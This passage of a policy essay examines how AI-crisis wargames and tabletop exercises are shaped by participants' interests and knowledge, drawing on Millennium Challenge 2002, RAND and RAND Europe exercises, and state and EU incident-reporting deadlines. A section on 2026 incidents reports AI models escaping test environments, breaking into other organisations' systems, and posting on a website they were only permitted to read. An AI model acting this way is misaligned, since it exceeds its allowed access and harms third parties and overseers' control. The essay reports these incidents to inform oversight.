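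## How do participants' interests affect what gets revised?

If NIST's two sets of instructions conflicted, the people who wrote them would be among the best placed to notice. But some participants may have reasons to hide a fault, and they could do so without lying. An official who has spent a year drafting Part A may not want to see it fail in front of colleagues, and the company that supplied the hospital's AI agent may favour whichever part is cheaper to follow.

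### What people have to lose

Players risk very little in a game, which made it easier for participants in the AI Futures games to shut down the world's data centres. If a game has a winner, players may also exploit its rules in ways that the people they represent could not.

People who take part in an exercise at work have a real stake in its outcome. For example, a regulator's deputy head who wrote the rule giving companies one hour to report a stolen model could steer the discussion away from the deadline. Afterwards, the deputy could change "the rule was unworkable" in the draft report to "participants were unfamiliar with the rule", or put the amendment last on next year's agenda. Fear for their careers can even lead participants to prevent an exercise from taking place, as it did when Russian generals faced an examination in 1911.

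The sponsor has influence before the exercise starts, because it usually approves the question, the scenario and the participants. A sponsor that wants a particular answer, as the Russian staff did at Kiev in 1914, can use all three to get it, and can decide afterwards who reads the report.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

In July and August 2002, US Joint Forces Command ran what was then the country's largest joint military experiment. It cost $250 million and combined computer simulations at 17 sites with live forces at nine. The command used the experiment to assess its own concept, "rapid decisive operations", which called for defeating an enemy quickly with better information and every form of national power.

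The command's documents differed on the purpose. One directive said that the events would "demonstrate and assess" the concept, while the analysis plan said that revising the concept could count as a success. General William Kernan, the head of the command, told reporters beforehand that the enemy would have free play and a chance to win.

Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, commanded that enemy, known as Red. He played a rogue general in a Gulf state, in a scenario set in 2007. The American side, Blue, sent him an ultimatum, rebuffed his attempts to talk, and moved more ships into the Gulf. Van Riper concluded that Blue was about to attack and struck first. He had sent sensitive orders by courier and signaled aircraft with lights, which left Blue little to intercept. According to Jones's *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes*, the attack sank 19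 American ships, including an aircraft carrier, within ten minutes.

The organisers then refloated most of the fleet, ruling that Red had destroyed only four ships, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. Van Riper's *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), a secret report of 12 August that became public through the National Security Archive in 2024, says that they based this number on the fewest ships Blue needed to continue. A retired naval officer had assessed the damage independently. When it emerged that the simulation had wrongly prevented Blue from shooting down air-launched missiles, the officer removed every hit by those missiles and recounted, which reduced Blue's losses by one cruiser.

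From 29 July the exercise director also bypassed Van Riper and sent instructions to his chief of staff. Van Riper stepped down as commander but stayed on as an adviser. Controllers told Red units to switch on their air-defence radars so that Blue could find and destroy them. When Blue lacked the strength to take four defended islands, the controllers had Red's troops on two of them surrender. When Blue could not find Van Riper's character, the controllers scripted his location each day until a raid killed the character as planned. Blue also fired 67 more missile interceptors than would have existed in 2007, even if the first 50 had arrived a year early.

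Kernan defended the interventions at a Pentagon briefing that September (*Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned (2002)*). He said Van Riper had treated an experiment as an exercise. The Navy would normally have fought from over the horizon, but the real ships had to use fixed training lanes close to shore, and the simulation had moved the virtual fleet there to match. Some of the ships' simulated defences kept firing at commercial traffic, so the organisers had turned them off. The real transport aircraft were available for only 36 hours, so the airborne landing could not wait for Blue to recover from a defeat. Kernan denied that anyone had decided the results in advance.

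Kernan had good reasons to restart. Thousands of troops had come to train, and the command could learn little more about its other ideas with the fleet sunk. *Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015) calls the event "corrupted", but Micah Zenko told Jones that the organisers would refloat ships if running such a complex game required it. The point about the training lanes is also serious. Van Riper's recount does not answer it, because the recount corrected a fault in the missile defences but left the ships where they were.

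The organisers' reasons for banning Red's chemical weapons are less convincing, mainly because they kept changing. On 29 July the director said using them did not suit the character Van Riper was playing. On 1 August the controllers said Blue's response would be too highly classified for the exercise. In September Kernan said there had been no time to wait for contamination to clear. All three could be true, but the shifting explanations suggest that the organisers would have imposed the ban anyway.

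How the command used the results mattered more than the restart. A scripted enemy is enough for some tests. For example, the American commander kept in touch with more than 400 planners and commanders from a transport aircraft during the experiment, and that result does not depend on whether Red could choose its own moves. But a scripted enemy cannot show that rapid decisive operations would defeat an enemy who adapts. The command could have replayed the first attack in simulation alone, with the fleet over the horizon. Kernan said that simulations were better for replays because troops did not have to wait for a reset.

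Kernan put forward two of the four main concepts the command had tested. He held back "effects-based operations" and the system for assessing an enemy's whole society because they needed more work, but he still expected effects-based operations to become the country's future way of fighting. U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* calls the event "a major milestone", and Jones found that the report described the loss of the carrier group as only "moderately unsuccessful".

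Van Riper had interests too. He wanted to win, he had a reputation as a critic, and his report is one side's account. But he graded the restrictions by how much they damaged the assessment, and rated several as minor. The command could have published his report beside its own, but it kept the report secret, and Jones waited 11 years for the government to release part of it. Meanwhile, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld had asked Kernan which lessons from the experiment the United States should apply to Iraq.

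### Bosses, senior players and sponsors

Similar interference happens in much smaller games. In *The Three Witches of War Gaming*, Downes-Martin (2014) warns game directors about three groups who may try to change a game for the worse: the directors' own superiors, senior leaders of player teams, and sponsors. Downes-Martin, a research professor at the Naval War College, once watched a retired three-star officer redesign a game while playing in it. The director did not stop the change, which seriously damaged the results for the four-star officer who had commissioned the game.

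Such people may mean well, but Downes-Martin argues that their success in other jobs makes them overconfident about game design, and that a change that looks sensible at lunchtime can make the morning's and afternoon's results impossible to compare. He also borrows a warning from research on scientific fraud, where the culprits usually thought they already knew the answer, were under career pressure, and worked in a field where nobody expected to reproduce an experiment exactly. All three conditions may apply to a wargame on an important policy.

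Downes-Martin's main remedy is for the director to interview the sponsor in person at the start. The director asks what the sponsor wants, why they want it, why they don't have it yet, and when they will leave the job. The third question can reveal an institutional quarrel or a previous game that failed. The fourth is there because a finding that arrives after the sponsor has left may have nobody responsible for acting on it. Staff are a poor substitute for the sponsor. Downes-Martin once heard the top priority from a sponsor's staff, insisted on meeting the sponsor, and was told something that contradicted them.

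Downes-Martin argues from experience and does not measure how often interference happens or how much it changes results. He is also a game designer arguing that game designers should have more authority. His advice on record-keeping is still sound. If a superior insists on a change, the director should warn of its likely effects, make it if ordered, and say in the report who asked for it, which readers of the Millennium Challenge report would have needed to know.

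### Would different players decide differently?

Most research on who plays compares players by expertise, rather than by whether they have something to defend. Reid Pauly's *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018) examined records of 26 political-military wargames that American strategic elites played between 1958 and 1972. The players were reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even against opponents that had none. They seem to have taken the decision seriously even though nobody could die. But they were also playing in front of colleagues, and an official who used nuclear weapons casually might have had to justify it at work afterward.

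Games with only a few senior players cannot separate those motives. Andrew Reddie, Bethany Goldblum and colleagues developed an online nuclear wargame, SIGNAL, partly to run many more games and vary the weapons available to players. Such experiments can isolate the effect of a weapon, but most people who join online do not have an agency or a plan to protect. In *Wargaming for International Relations Research*, Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022) argue that wargames can be used to study how groups deliberate, which a survey of individuals would miss.

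Ordinary people may be better substitutes for officials than officials think. Joshua Kertzer's *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022) compared how political elites and the public responded to 162 matched experimental treatments, and concluded that political scientists exaggerate the difference. Most of these were not wargames, so the result is only suggestive. It gives some support to using students to find out whether a draft AI rule is confusing, but it isn't evidence about whether the rule's author would admit that it is.

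An experiment could test whether officials are less likely to blame a procedure they wrote themselves. Organisers could give the same faulty procedure to the officials who wrote it and to officials of similar rank from another agency, then count how often each group blamed the procedure and how often it blamed the players.

### Who played Robot Insurgency?

Smith and colleagues published a breakdown of the people in RAND's four runs, which few organisers do. "Principals" held the most senior government posts.

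| Run | Current or former principals | Current or former government staff | Senior analysts | Junior analysts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 2 | 14 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 13 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 9 | 12 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 11 |

Only 17 of the 50 places went to current or former officials, and 11 of those were in the last run. In the third run, almost all the participants were analysts playing cabinet members. It is therefore risky to treat "all four groups" as four samples of how the US government would react. The table also combines current and former officials, so readers cannot tell how many players still had a policy to defend or the power to change one.

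The fourth run also can't show how officials differ from analysts, since it was only one group and RAND had made small changes to the scenario along the way. The points on which the groups agreed are more useful. Analysts asked for better analysis of AI attacks, as might be expected, but so did the fourth group, which was made up entirely of officials. Officials may have their own reasons to favour bigger budgets, though.

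RAND looked for people whose offices dealt with AI or might be affected by it, then added others whom invitees and its own experts recommended. People who thought the subject overblown were probably less likely to take part. RAND names War, State, Treasury and Commerce among the government departments from which it invited players, but does not mention Homeland Security, whose infrastructure list the players found inadequate.

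The table has no column for companies, which is a serious gap because the exercise's players wanted to shut down privately owned systems and noted that AI talent was concentrated in the private sector. Someone from a robot manufacturer could have told them whether a remote shutdown was possible.

RAND's role as sponsor deserves the same scrutiny. It paid for the work partly with gifts from donors including Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, an investor who has long warned about catastrophic risks from AI. RAND says that donors have no influence over its findings, but gifts can still affect which questions a research centre has the money to study, and RAND chose to emphasise loss of control in this scenario.

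### Companies that advise, sell and may be regulated

An AI company may know better than any official how long it takes to trace a stolen model. It may also sell the tracing tools and have to obey whatever rule the exercise produces. In its exercises, the Army asked executives which existing tools could fill its gaps, which made them both experts and sellers.

If a company's security chief says during an exercise that an investigation takes 24 hours, officials cannot easily tell whether that is a fact or a negotiating position on the reporting deadline. To check, an evaluator could give the company's staff a set of test logs and time how long they take to identify the stolen model. A supplier may have the opposite bias and favour a scenario in which its own product would have solved the problem.

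Companies sometimes ask for regulation. *AI Doomsday Fears Mount as Researchers Warn of Existential Risks* reports that OpenAI has called for mandatory federal safety rules based on what AI systems can do. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), however, Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, pointed to the company's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for compulsory outside audits. OpenAI replied that it was working on safeguards that governments did not yet require, including a formal policy for reporting serious incidents publicly. A company can want a single national rule and still object to outside audits, so an organiser should ask about the particular clause at issue.

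Some companies now run their own exercises. Anthropic's safety policy provides for "incident readiness exercises", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Existential Safety Strategy* (2025). In October 2026, Axios reported that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through scenarios for a public and political revolt after an AI catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, power or water. Many insiders expected a major incident within six to 12 months. Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens* notes that the planning concentrated on educating Congress, and NDTV reported that the companies wanted to influence the laws that leaders would consider after a catastrophe.

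An OpenAI spokesperson said its teams "discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios" to prepare for various circumstances, and did not treat the scenarios as inevitable (Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*). Anthropic declined to comment. The spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI holds exercises but did not say whether any deal with legislation. It is also unclear how much of what Axios described was role play and how much was ordinary strategy meetings.

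It would be irresponsible for a company not to prepare for its product causing a disaster, but the plan for Congress raises a separate concern. After a catastrophe, legislators may want a bill within days, and a company that has already practised the argument could hand them one. The exercise would then have revised public policy even though no policy owner took part and no outsider saw what went wrong during it. The company's bill might be good, but a team whose job is to contain public anger has little reason to ask whether the company should have released the model.

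Candour has also become riskier for AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic both moved towards stock market listings in the autumn, and Tom's Hardware reports that nearly a third of Anthropic's prospectus was about existential risk. Some executives would rather not learn from an exercise that staff could not switch off an escaped agent, because the company's lawyers might then have to consider whether to tell investors.

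### Who should be in the room?

Policy owners can act on an exercise's findings, but they also have the most to defend. Outsiders can call a rule unworkable without risking a promotion, but they can't amend it. Choosing participants from only one group leaves one of these problems unsolved.

A better arrangement is for the policy owner to agree to the test in advance and then stay out of the parts where a personal stake does the most harm. For example, the official who drafted an AI reporting rule could watch while people from another agency and a company try to follow it. The drafter could answer questions of fact but not explain what a confusing sentence was meant to say, since nobody will be there to explain it during a real incident. Somebody else would adjudicate and write the first report. However, the drafter may blame the players for not knowing the procedure, and won't experience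 the difficulty of following it.

Non-attribution, a promise not to reveal who said what, makes it easier for an official to admit that a plan would fail. But it also prevents readers from discounting self-serving advice. They would weigh a participant's claim that audits would not work differently if they knew it came from a company's lobbyist rather than an auditor. Organisers can give the speaker's type of employer without the name, though this offers little protection in a group with only one chip manufacturer.

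An opposing team from outside the sponsor's organisation can look for the attack or loophole that the drafters would prefer not to see. It costs more and may waste time on tricks that work only in the game. Its independence is worth little if the sponsor controls the umpires. Van Riper could plan his attack freely, but the organisers decided that most of it had not happened. The team therefore needs an adjudicator who does not answer to the sponsor, and the right to publish its own account.

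Companies could attend a separate session to explain what their systems can do, take part in a timed test if necessary, and leave before officials discuss what the law should require. Officials would get the companies' expertise with less lobbying, but would lose the chance to see how a company behaves under pressure. The organisers might therefore bring the companies back for the simulated crisis and exclude them only from drafting. Meeting each company alone would protect trade secrets, but it would take more days, and officials would not hear one company correct another.

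Downes-Martin suggests giving the game's organisers money that the sponsor does not control, which makes it easier for them to refuse a bad request. But a sponsor who is not paying may care less about the result. Recording every mid-game change costs almost nothing by comparison. If Joint Forces Command had published such a record in 2002, readers could have seen on one page that the fleet was sunk, who returned it to the game, and which conclusions came afterwards.

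## How does what participants know affect what gets revised?

Participants with nothing to defend can still recommend the wrong change if they lack an important fact. Suppose officials playing a cabinet decide not to shut down an AI model because nobody can tell them which hospitals depend on it. If no ministry keeps a list of those hospitals, the exercise has exposed a real gap, and the government should create the list. But if the health ministry already has one and had no player in the exercise, the after-action report may recommend paying to create a list that already exists.

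Organisers often withhold a fact, as RAND did when it hid the attacker's identity in Robot Insurgency. This tests a policy fairly if officials would probably lack the same fact in a real crisis. The organisers know what is missing, so they can supply it later and see what changes.

Other gaps come from what the participants don't know. An AI company's engineer may know that the company deletes its logs after 30 days, while the official who wrote the reporting rule assumes that it keeps them for a year. The facilitator, who has to decide whether the company can trace an attack, may know less than either of them. If the facilitator guesses that tracing takes a day and it takes two weeks, the players will write a rule that assumes the company can trace attacks faster than it can. Nobody planned this gap, so the after-action report probably won't mention it.

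### FlowGPT and its rival

In 2026, senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France took part in three exercises about a government that knew less than the company it was dealing with. RAND Europe developed the exercises with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of the Day After method in which 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members over two turns.

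In the first turn, criminals were using a fictional model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks. The state had publicly backed and funded FlowGPT's developer. Ministers had no reliable way to assess the model, so they depended on the developer's assessments, which were voluntary and possibly biased. Ministers did have some leverage, because the public funding gave the developer a reason to answer their questions.

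In the second turn, a competitor released an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. It was as capable as FlowGPT and had few safety constraints. Restricting FlowGPT would now achieve much less, since criminals could switch to the new model, and the government had no leverage over its developer.

The officials proposed six reforms, some of which respond mainly to one turn:

| Proposed reform | Turn | Problem it addresses |
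|---|---|---|
| Use public funding and procurement to obtain information from developers | First | The developer decided what ministers knew |
| Build independent capacity to evaluate AI risks | First, but useful in both | Ministers could not check the developer's account |
| Agree beforehand when an AI incident becomes a national crisis | Both | Players debated what they were facing instead of responding |
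| Review the exposure of infrastructure and government systems | Both, but more urgent in the second | Agencies did not know what to protect first |
| Prepare specific advice for the most exposed organisations | Both, but more urgent in the second | Broad warnings were less useful |
| Create international frameworks that can start quickly | Second | Models crossed borders faster than governments could negotiate |

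A government that had played only the first turn might have written better contracts with its national AI company and thought it was prepared, but those contracts would have no effect on the rival model. Independent evaluators would still be useful in the second turn, and they could download the rival model instead of having to ask its developer for access. They could tell ministers which systems it threatened, but they could not withdraw it.

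The second turn depends on how soon an open-weight rival catches up. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, argues that a company's restraint lasts only until somebody else builds the same thing. It cites a popular leaderboard on which the best closed model leads the best open one by 3.3 per cent. The leaderboard is a rather poor measure of hacking ability, so "equivalent capabilities" may overstate what the rival can do. RAND Europe could test how much this matters by having the rival arrive six months later, which would give ministers time to use their leverage over FlowGPT's developer and repair exposed systems.

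The scenario made the players' government dependent on the developer from the start, so the players did not discover this themselves, though the assumption is realistic. CEPA's *Europe should blame itself for its Mythos exclusion* argues that the EU has legal authority over advanced models but no body that companies and security agencies trust to test sensitive ones, whereas Britain designed its institute for that job. The same institute helped to develop the exercises, so the call for independent evaluation can't have surprised the organisers. The call still deserves to be taken seriously, mainly because the gap in Europe is real, and less because three groups of players noticed it in a scenario that pointed them towards it.

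### Cyber Surprise

RAND's Cyber Surprise scenario concerns ignorance about a rival country. *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise* describes six runs in 2025, in which RAND analysts, outside experts and some former senior security officials played the US president's cabinet-level advisers. In the scenario, American intelligence discovers that China has a system called LING MAO, which can analyse, write and repair software automatically. China is using it to fix weaknesses in its networks that American spies have exploited for years.

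Over the following week, cyberattacks hit American manufacturing, banking and telecommunications, and cripple systems in Taiwan as a typhoon approaches. The evidence points to China but is not conclusive. An AI that has escaped its operators could be responsible, or someone else could be exploiting the confusion.

Many players wanted to act aggressively. They proposed sabotaging LING MAO or using the remaining access to Chinese networks before it disappeared, and some suggested an intelligence operation to acquire the model. Several described the situation as "use it or lose it". Players also lacked reliable intelligence about what LING MAO could do and how far comparable American models had progressed. This ignorance may have made them aggressive, but it doesn't follow that better intelligence would make a real president more cautious.

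The six runs can't support that conclusion, because the organisers withheld the same facts every time, leaving no well-informed group of players for comparison. The briefing also gave players a separate reason to hurry by telling them that American access was vanishing. A player who knew exactly what LING MAO could do would still have lost that access by waiting. If LING MAO was even better than the players feared, knowing this might have made them more aggressive.

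The deadline in the briefing has some basis in reality. Booth and Reddie (2026), in *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?*, point out that cyber capabilities often lose value once the other side learns of them, because it can repair the weakness. But RAND wrote this pressure into the scenario, and treating it as a result would repeat the mistake British strategists made in 1905, when they took a game's assumptions for its findings. The players decided how to respond to it. They could have accepted the loss of access and concentrated on defence, but many preferred to risk retaliation.

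Other games suggest that the kind of ignorance matters. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, report that players who believed in a first-mover advantage wanted more aggressive action. This is somewhat better evidence than Cyber Surprise offers, because players with different beliefs responded to the same scenario. In games that The Republic of Agora (2025) describes, experts playing American leaders faced a massive cyberattack by Russia, China or Iran. Doubt about the attacker seems to have held them back. However, the scenarios also differed in their level of destruction and international situation, so it is hard to say how much of the restraint came from the doubt.

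People may hesitate when they don't know whom to attack, and hurry when they know the rival but not its strength. Players in Cyber Surprise knew neither, so the game is a poor test of either effect. RAND has since started playing Breakwater, a game about when competitors in an AI race resort to sabotage or force. According to RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), the game examines, among other things, how beliefs about the pace of AI development affect the risks players will take.

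Players can also fill a gap in the briefing with something they learned at work. Defense One (2026) reported that at the congressional simulation in July 2026, Representative Michael McCaul mentioned the committee's briefings on Anthropic's Mythos model and added, "we know China is three to five months behind us". A player who brought that estimate to Cyber Surprise would probably see LING MAO as an alarming exception. Another who thought China was already level with the United States would find it unsurprising, and might give different advice without saying why, so the reason would be missing from the notes.

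The players did not know how good American AI models were. In a real crisis, the president could telephone the heads of the American AI companies and ask. If they would answer, the players lacked this fact only because nobody from a company was there to supply it. If they would refuse, or if nobody in government could judge the answer, the exercise exposed a real weakness. RAND could find out by asking the companies.

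### What keeps information out of the room

An intelligence officer who knows how well a Chinese AI model performs can't discuss it in front of academics who lack security clearances. Organisers can exclude the academics or leave out the information, at the risk of the flawed conclusions that officials described to GAO. RAND's *Wargaming the Home Front* describes a compromise. After a series of games about attacks on the United States, one of which examined how California's state and local officials worked with federal partners, RAND published its findings in a public volume and put others in a classified one. A county official who has only the public volume may still be unable to tell whether a recommendation is poorly supported or rests on classified evidence.

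Companies also keep secrets. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that other AI executives were still demanding details three days after OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into another company's systems during a test. OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no timetable. A company this careful after a real attack is unlikely to describe its weaknesses to competitors in a game. When Anthropic disclosed similar incidents, it withheld most of the records, in this case to protect the organisations its models had attacked.

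Competition law can stop rivals from exchanging commercially sensitive information as well as from fixing prices. A cautious lawyer may tell a company's staff not to discuss release dates or spare computing power in front of a competitor, although a government preparing for a capability jump would like to know both. Organisers can collect this information from each company privately and give the players only a range.

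Liability makes people cautious about admitting faults. If a security chief says during an exercise that the company's monitoring has missed attacks before, a lawyer could later use the remark to argue that the company knew about the danger. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) already lists a Hugging Face lawsuit in its record of incidents involving OpenAI's agents. OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

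Even when participants learn a fact, they may not be allowed to pass it on. Security teams commonly mark information with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that limit how far recipients may share it. The strictest label, red, restricts information to the individuals who received it. An official who learns under that label that a reporting rule is unworkable can't put the reason in the after-action report, so the minister who could amend the rule may never learn it. The European players had to make a related choice between keeping intelligence about the attacks within a small group of trusted allies and sharing it widely, possibly even with adversaries.

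Lucas, who took part in CISA's AI exercise and otherwise praised it, argues in *Thoughts* that an exercise on "information sharing" in general is unlikely to get far. Lucas considers the problem too broad because there are so many kinds of information and so many relationships between those who have it and those who want it. A single group can contain a company's customers, suppliers and competitors. The Justice Department and the Defense Department have different missions and data, and even public agencies sometimes struggle to share with one another.

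Lucas suspects that companies often have a channel but consider it too risky to use. If so, adding another phone number to a playbook won't help. Organisers should first ask what information each participant lacks and what it would risk by sharing information in return. For instance, a cloud provider might notice that a customer's AI agent is attacking a hospital. Players could then test whether the provider may warn the hospital before speaking to the customer, and who makes that decision. They could also test what the hospital may tell the police. Each answer could change a particular clause in a contract or playbook.

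Lucas also doubts that AI incidents are different enough to need special arrangements, and thinks existing arrangements in fields such as health care and finance could adapt. Organisers could test this by giving players only the existing procedures and seeing where those fail.

### How governments learned of the 2026 incidents

The incidents of summer 2026 can be used to check what the exercises assume. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that its models had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, which had announced the attack the week before. OpenAI's security team had noticed unusual activity, but Hugging Face had detected the intrusion itself and was already containing it when the two companies made contact. OpenAI established that its own models were responsible, so the attribution came from the developer, not from the kind of government analysis that RAND's players had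 wanted.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began on 23 July and by the next day had found three incidents in which its models had entered other organisations' systems. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic and its testing partner had both believed the tests were cut off from the internet. When Anthropic tried to contact the affected organisations, the two it could reach had not noticed anything either.

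In the FlowGPT exercises, ministers worried that the developer's account might be biased. Anthropic could not give any account of those incidents for about three months. Better communication between companies and governments would not have revealed them in May or June, because neither side knew about them. Governments would have needed someone to monitor the tests. OpenAI has since asked California to require such monitoring, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

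California's AI safety law already required developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if lives were in immediate danger (The National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). Because the deadline starts on discovery, it does not help when nobody notices the incident. The law also did not cover OpenAI's incident, as Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. An exercise that began with a company realising it had lost control of a model could have exposed the law's narrow definition, but it would have skipped the months in which the company did not know.

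Public authorities did not all learn the same things at the same time. On 31 July, European Commission officials said that both companies had told them about the incidents before making them public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. That day, the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing. Their letter (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026) relied on OpenAI's own post and press reports. The two members may have known more than they cited, but they clearly lacked a good deal of information. Exercise organisers who give "the government" a single briefing would miss this difference.

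In November, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told journalists that companies had reported incidents as the law required, but that the European Commission still had no overall picture. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the Commission had just asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred and which were in Europe. It had learned of some cases from the press. Virkkunen added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

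In one such incident, in May, OpenAI agents posted thousands of messages on a German website that they only had permission to read, which became public in September. OpenAI had sent the Commission an incident report, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover*. The public and the Commission therefore had different information, and an official who knew about the incident might not have been free to mention it in an exercise that summer.

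The Commission also had a stronger form of leverage than the FlowGPT ministers, who had only money and contracts. Since 2 August it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on advanced models. According to Bot Mutiny, which cites Euronews, the Commission's AI Office sent formal requests for information in October after deciding that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient. Enforcement has been slow. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that the Commission was still assessing the replies and might open formal investigations that month or in January. Lawyers also question whether the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and both companies were running tests.

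The exercises were therefore right that governments depend on developers, but optimistic about almost everything else. An exercise closer to the events of 2026 would begin with a complaint from a website, an incomplete report from a company and a newspaper article about a third incident, rather than with an expert briefing the whole cabinet. The players would have to work out whether the incidents were connected.

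### Briefing, recording and replaying

When every player hears the same briefing, nobody has a fact that anyone else needs, so information sharing can't fail. Organisers who want to test it should brief each role separately, as the umpires did with opposing teams in 1905. The person playing the developer might learn that a test system has been contacting outside computers, while the person playing the regulator hears only that a hospital has a problem. The organisers then watch whether players following the existing procedure put the two facts together in time to make a difference.

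Separate briefings take longer to write, and they can contain mistakes that none of the players can correct. An engineer from an AI company could check the developer's briefing beforehand without taking part in the exercise. That would also help a facilitator who doesn't know how long it takes to trace an attack. A player might overlook the important line, so the organisers should ask afterwards who read it and chose not to pass it on.

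The notetaker should keep a record of each missing fact and why the decision-maker lacked it. In an exercise about a dangerous model, part of the record might look like this:

| Missing fact | Who had it | Why it did not arrive | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is using the model for attacks | Organisers | They withheld it to test the plan | Judge the plan without it, then replay |
| The developer saw warning signs last week | Developer | Its lawyers wanted more certainty | Amend the reporting rule |
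| Which hospitals use the model | Health ministry | The ministry had no player | Invite the ministry and leave the policy alone |
| Whether the developer can disable copies | Nobody present | The facilitator guessed | Ask engineers before drafting anything |

Only the second line supports an immediate policy change. Without the record, all four could end up in the after-action report as "improve information sharing".

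Organisers can test whether a missing fact matters by supplying it and having the players decide again. In Robot Insurgency, Smith and colleagues proposed a similar test for missing capabilities. In the FlowGPT exercise, ministers could decide once and then receive an independent assessment confirming that the model was much more dangerous than its developer had said. If they restricted the model only after seeing the assessment, the government would have a good reason to pay for such assessments.

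Ministers might well refuse to act against the company. Shamir and colleagues report that doing so would have meant admitting a failure of governance and accepting the political and economic consequences of turning on a strategic asset. A better assessment would not remove those consequences. If ministers would make the same decision whether or not they knew the fact, the government might do more good by taking such decisions away from the ministry that funded the company.

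Players who have already defended a decision may be reluctant to change it, and can easily guess why the organisers are asking again. A second group should therefore receive the fact from the start. Booth and Reddie's game Tantalus extends SIGNAL's experimental approach to deterrence in cyberspace.

Cyber Surprise would suit this approach. RAND could tell some groups exactly how capable LING MAO is and leave others guessing. Separately, it could tell some groups that the United States will lose its access to Chinese networks within days, and others that the access will last another year. If players favour sabotage whenever that access is about to end, regardless of how much they know about LING MAO, then better intelligence about Chinese AI won't make them more cautious, and the government needs a plan for losing the access. If the well-informed groups are more cautious under either deadline,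 the case for spending more on that intelligence is much stronger. RAND should also ask each player privately, before the briefing, how far behind the United States they believe China to be.

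## How can an exercise test a draft AI rule, and how much can a few runs prove?

RAND could learn more from Cyber Surprise by giving different groups different facts. A regulator can test a rule in a similar way, by having some groups follow one draft and other groups follow another. The deadline for reporting a serious AI incident would be a good rule to test, because lawmakers have set very different deadlines.

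A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have given companies a 72-hour deadline. *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, by the American law firm Fisher Phillips, calls that deadline aggressive. SB 53, which California passed a year later, allows 15 days. New York has since set its deadline at 72 hours, and the EU's code of practice varies the deadline with the harm. The table draws on AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) and the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025).

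| Text | Deadline for the first report | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days | Discovering the incident |
| New York, from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | Determining that an incident has happened, or learning enough to reasonably believe it |
| EU code | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Becoming aware of the model's involvement |

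Both states also have a 24-hour deadline for incidents that threaten imminent death or serious injury. The EU code is voluntary, and according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies may show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act.

A short deadline for reporting an incident could let the authorities warn the next victim, while a longer one gives the company's engineers time to contain the incident and find out what happened before they have to explain it. Both arguments depend on how people behave under pressure, so an exercise can help policymakers choose between them.

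### A regulator with two drafts

In this invented example, a state has created an AI safety office that can set the reporting deadline by regulation. The office has two drafts that differ only in the deadline, which is either 15 days or 72 hours from discovery. Its director has agreed to receive the results of an exercise by 30 April and must publish the final rule by 1 July.

This would be harder to arrange in California, where the Office of Emergency Services receives the reports but the Legislature wrote the 15 days into the statute. From 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law every year, but only to the definitions of the models and developers it covers. New York's office has a more direct route, because from 2028 it must publish an annual report that includes any changes to the law it recommends.

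The director's staff write down what would have to be true for 72 hours to be the better choice:

- The company knows something useful within three days.
- The office can do something with an early report that reduces the harm.
- Writing the report does not seriously delay the work of stopping the incident.
- The office can tell an urgent report from a trivial one.

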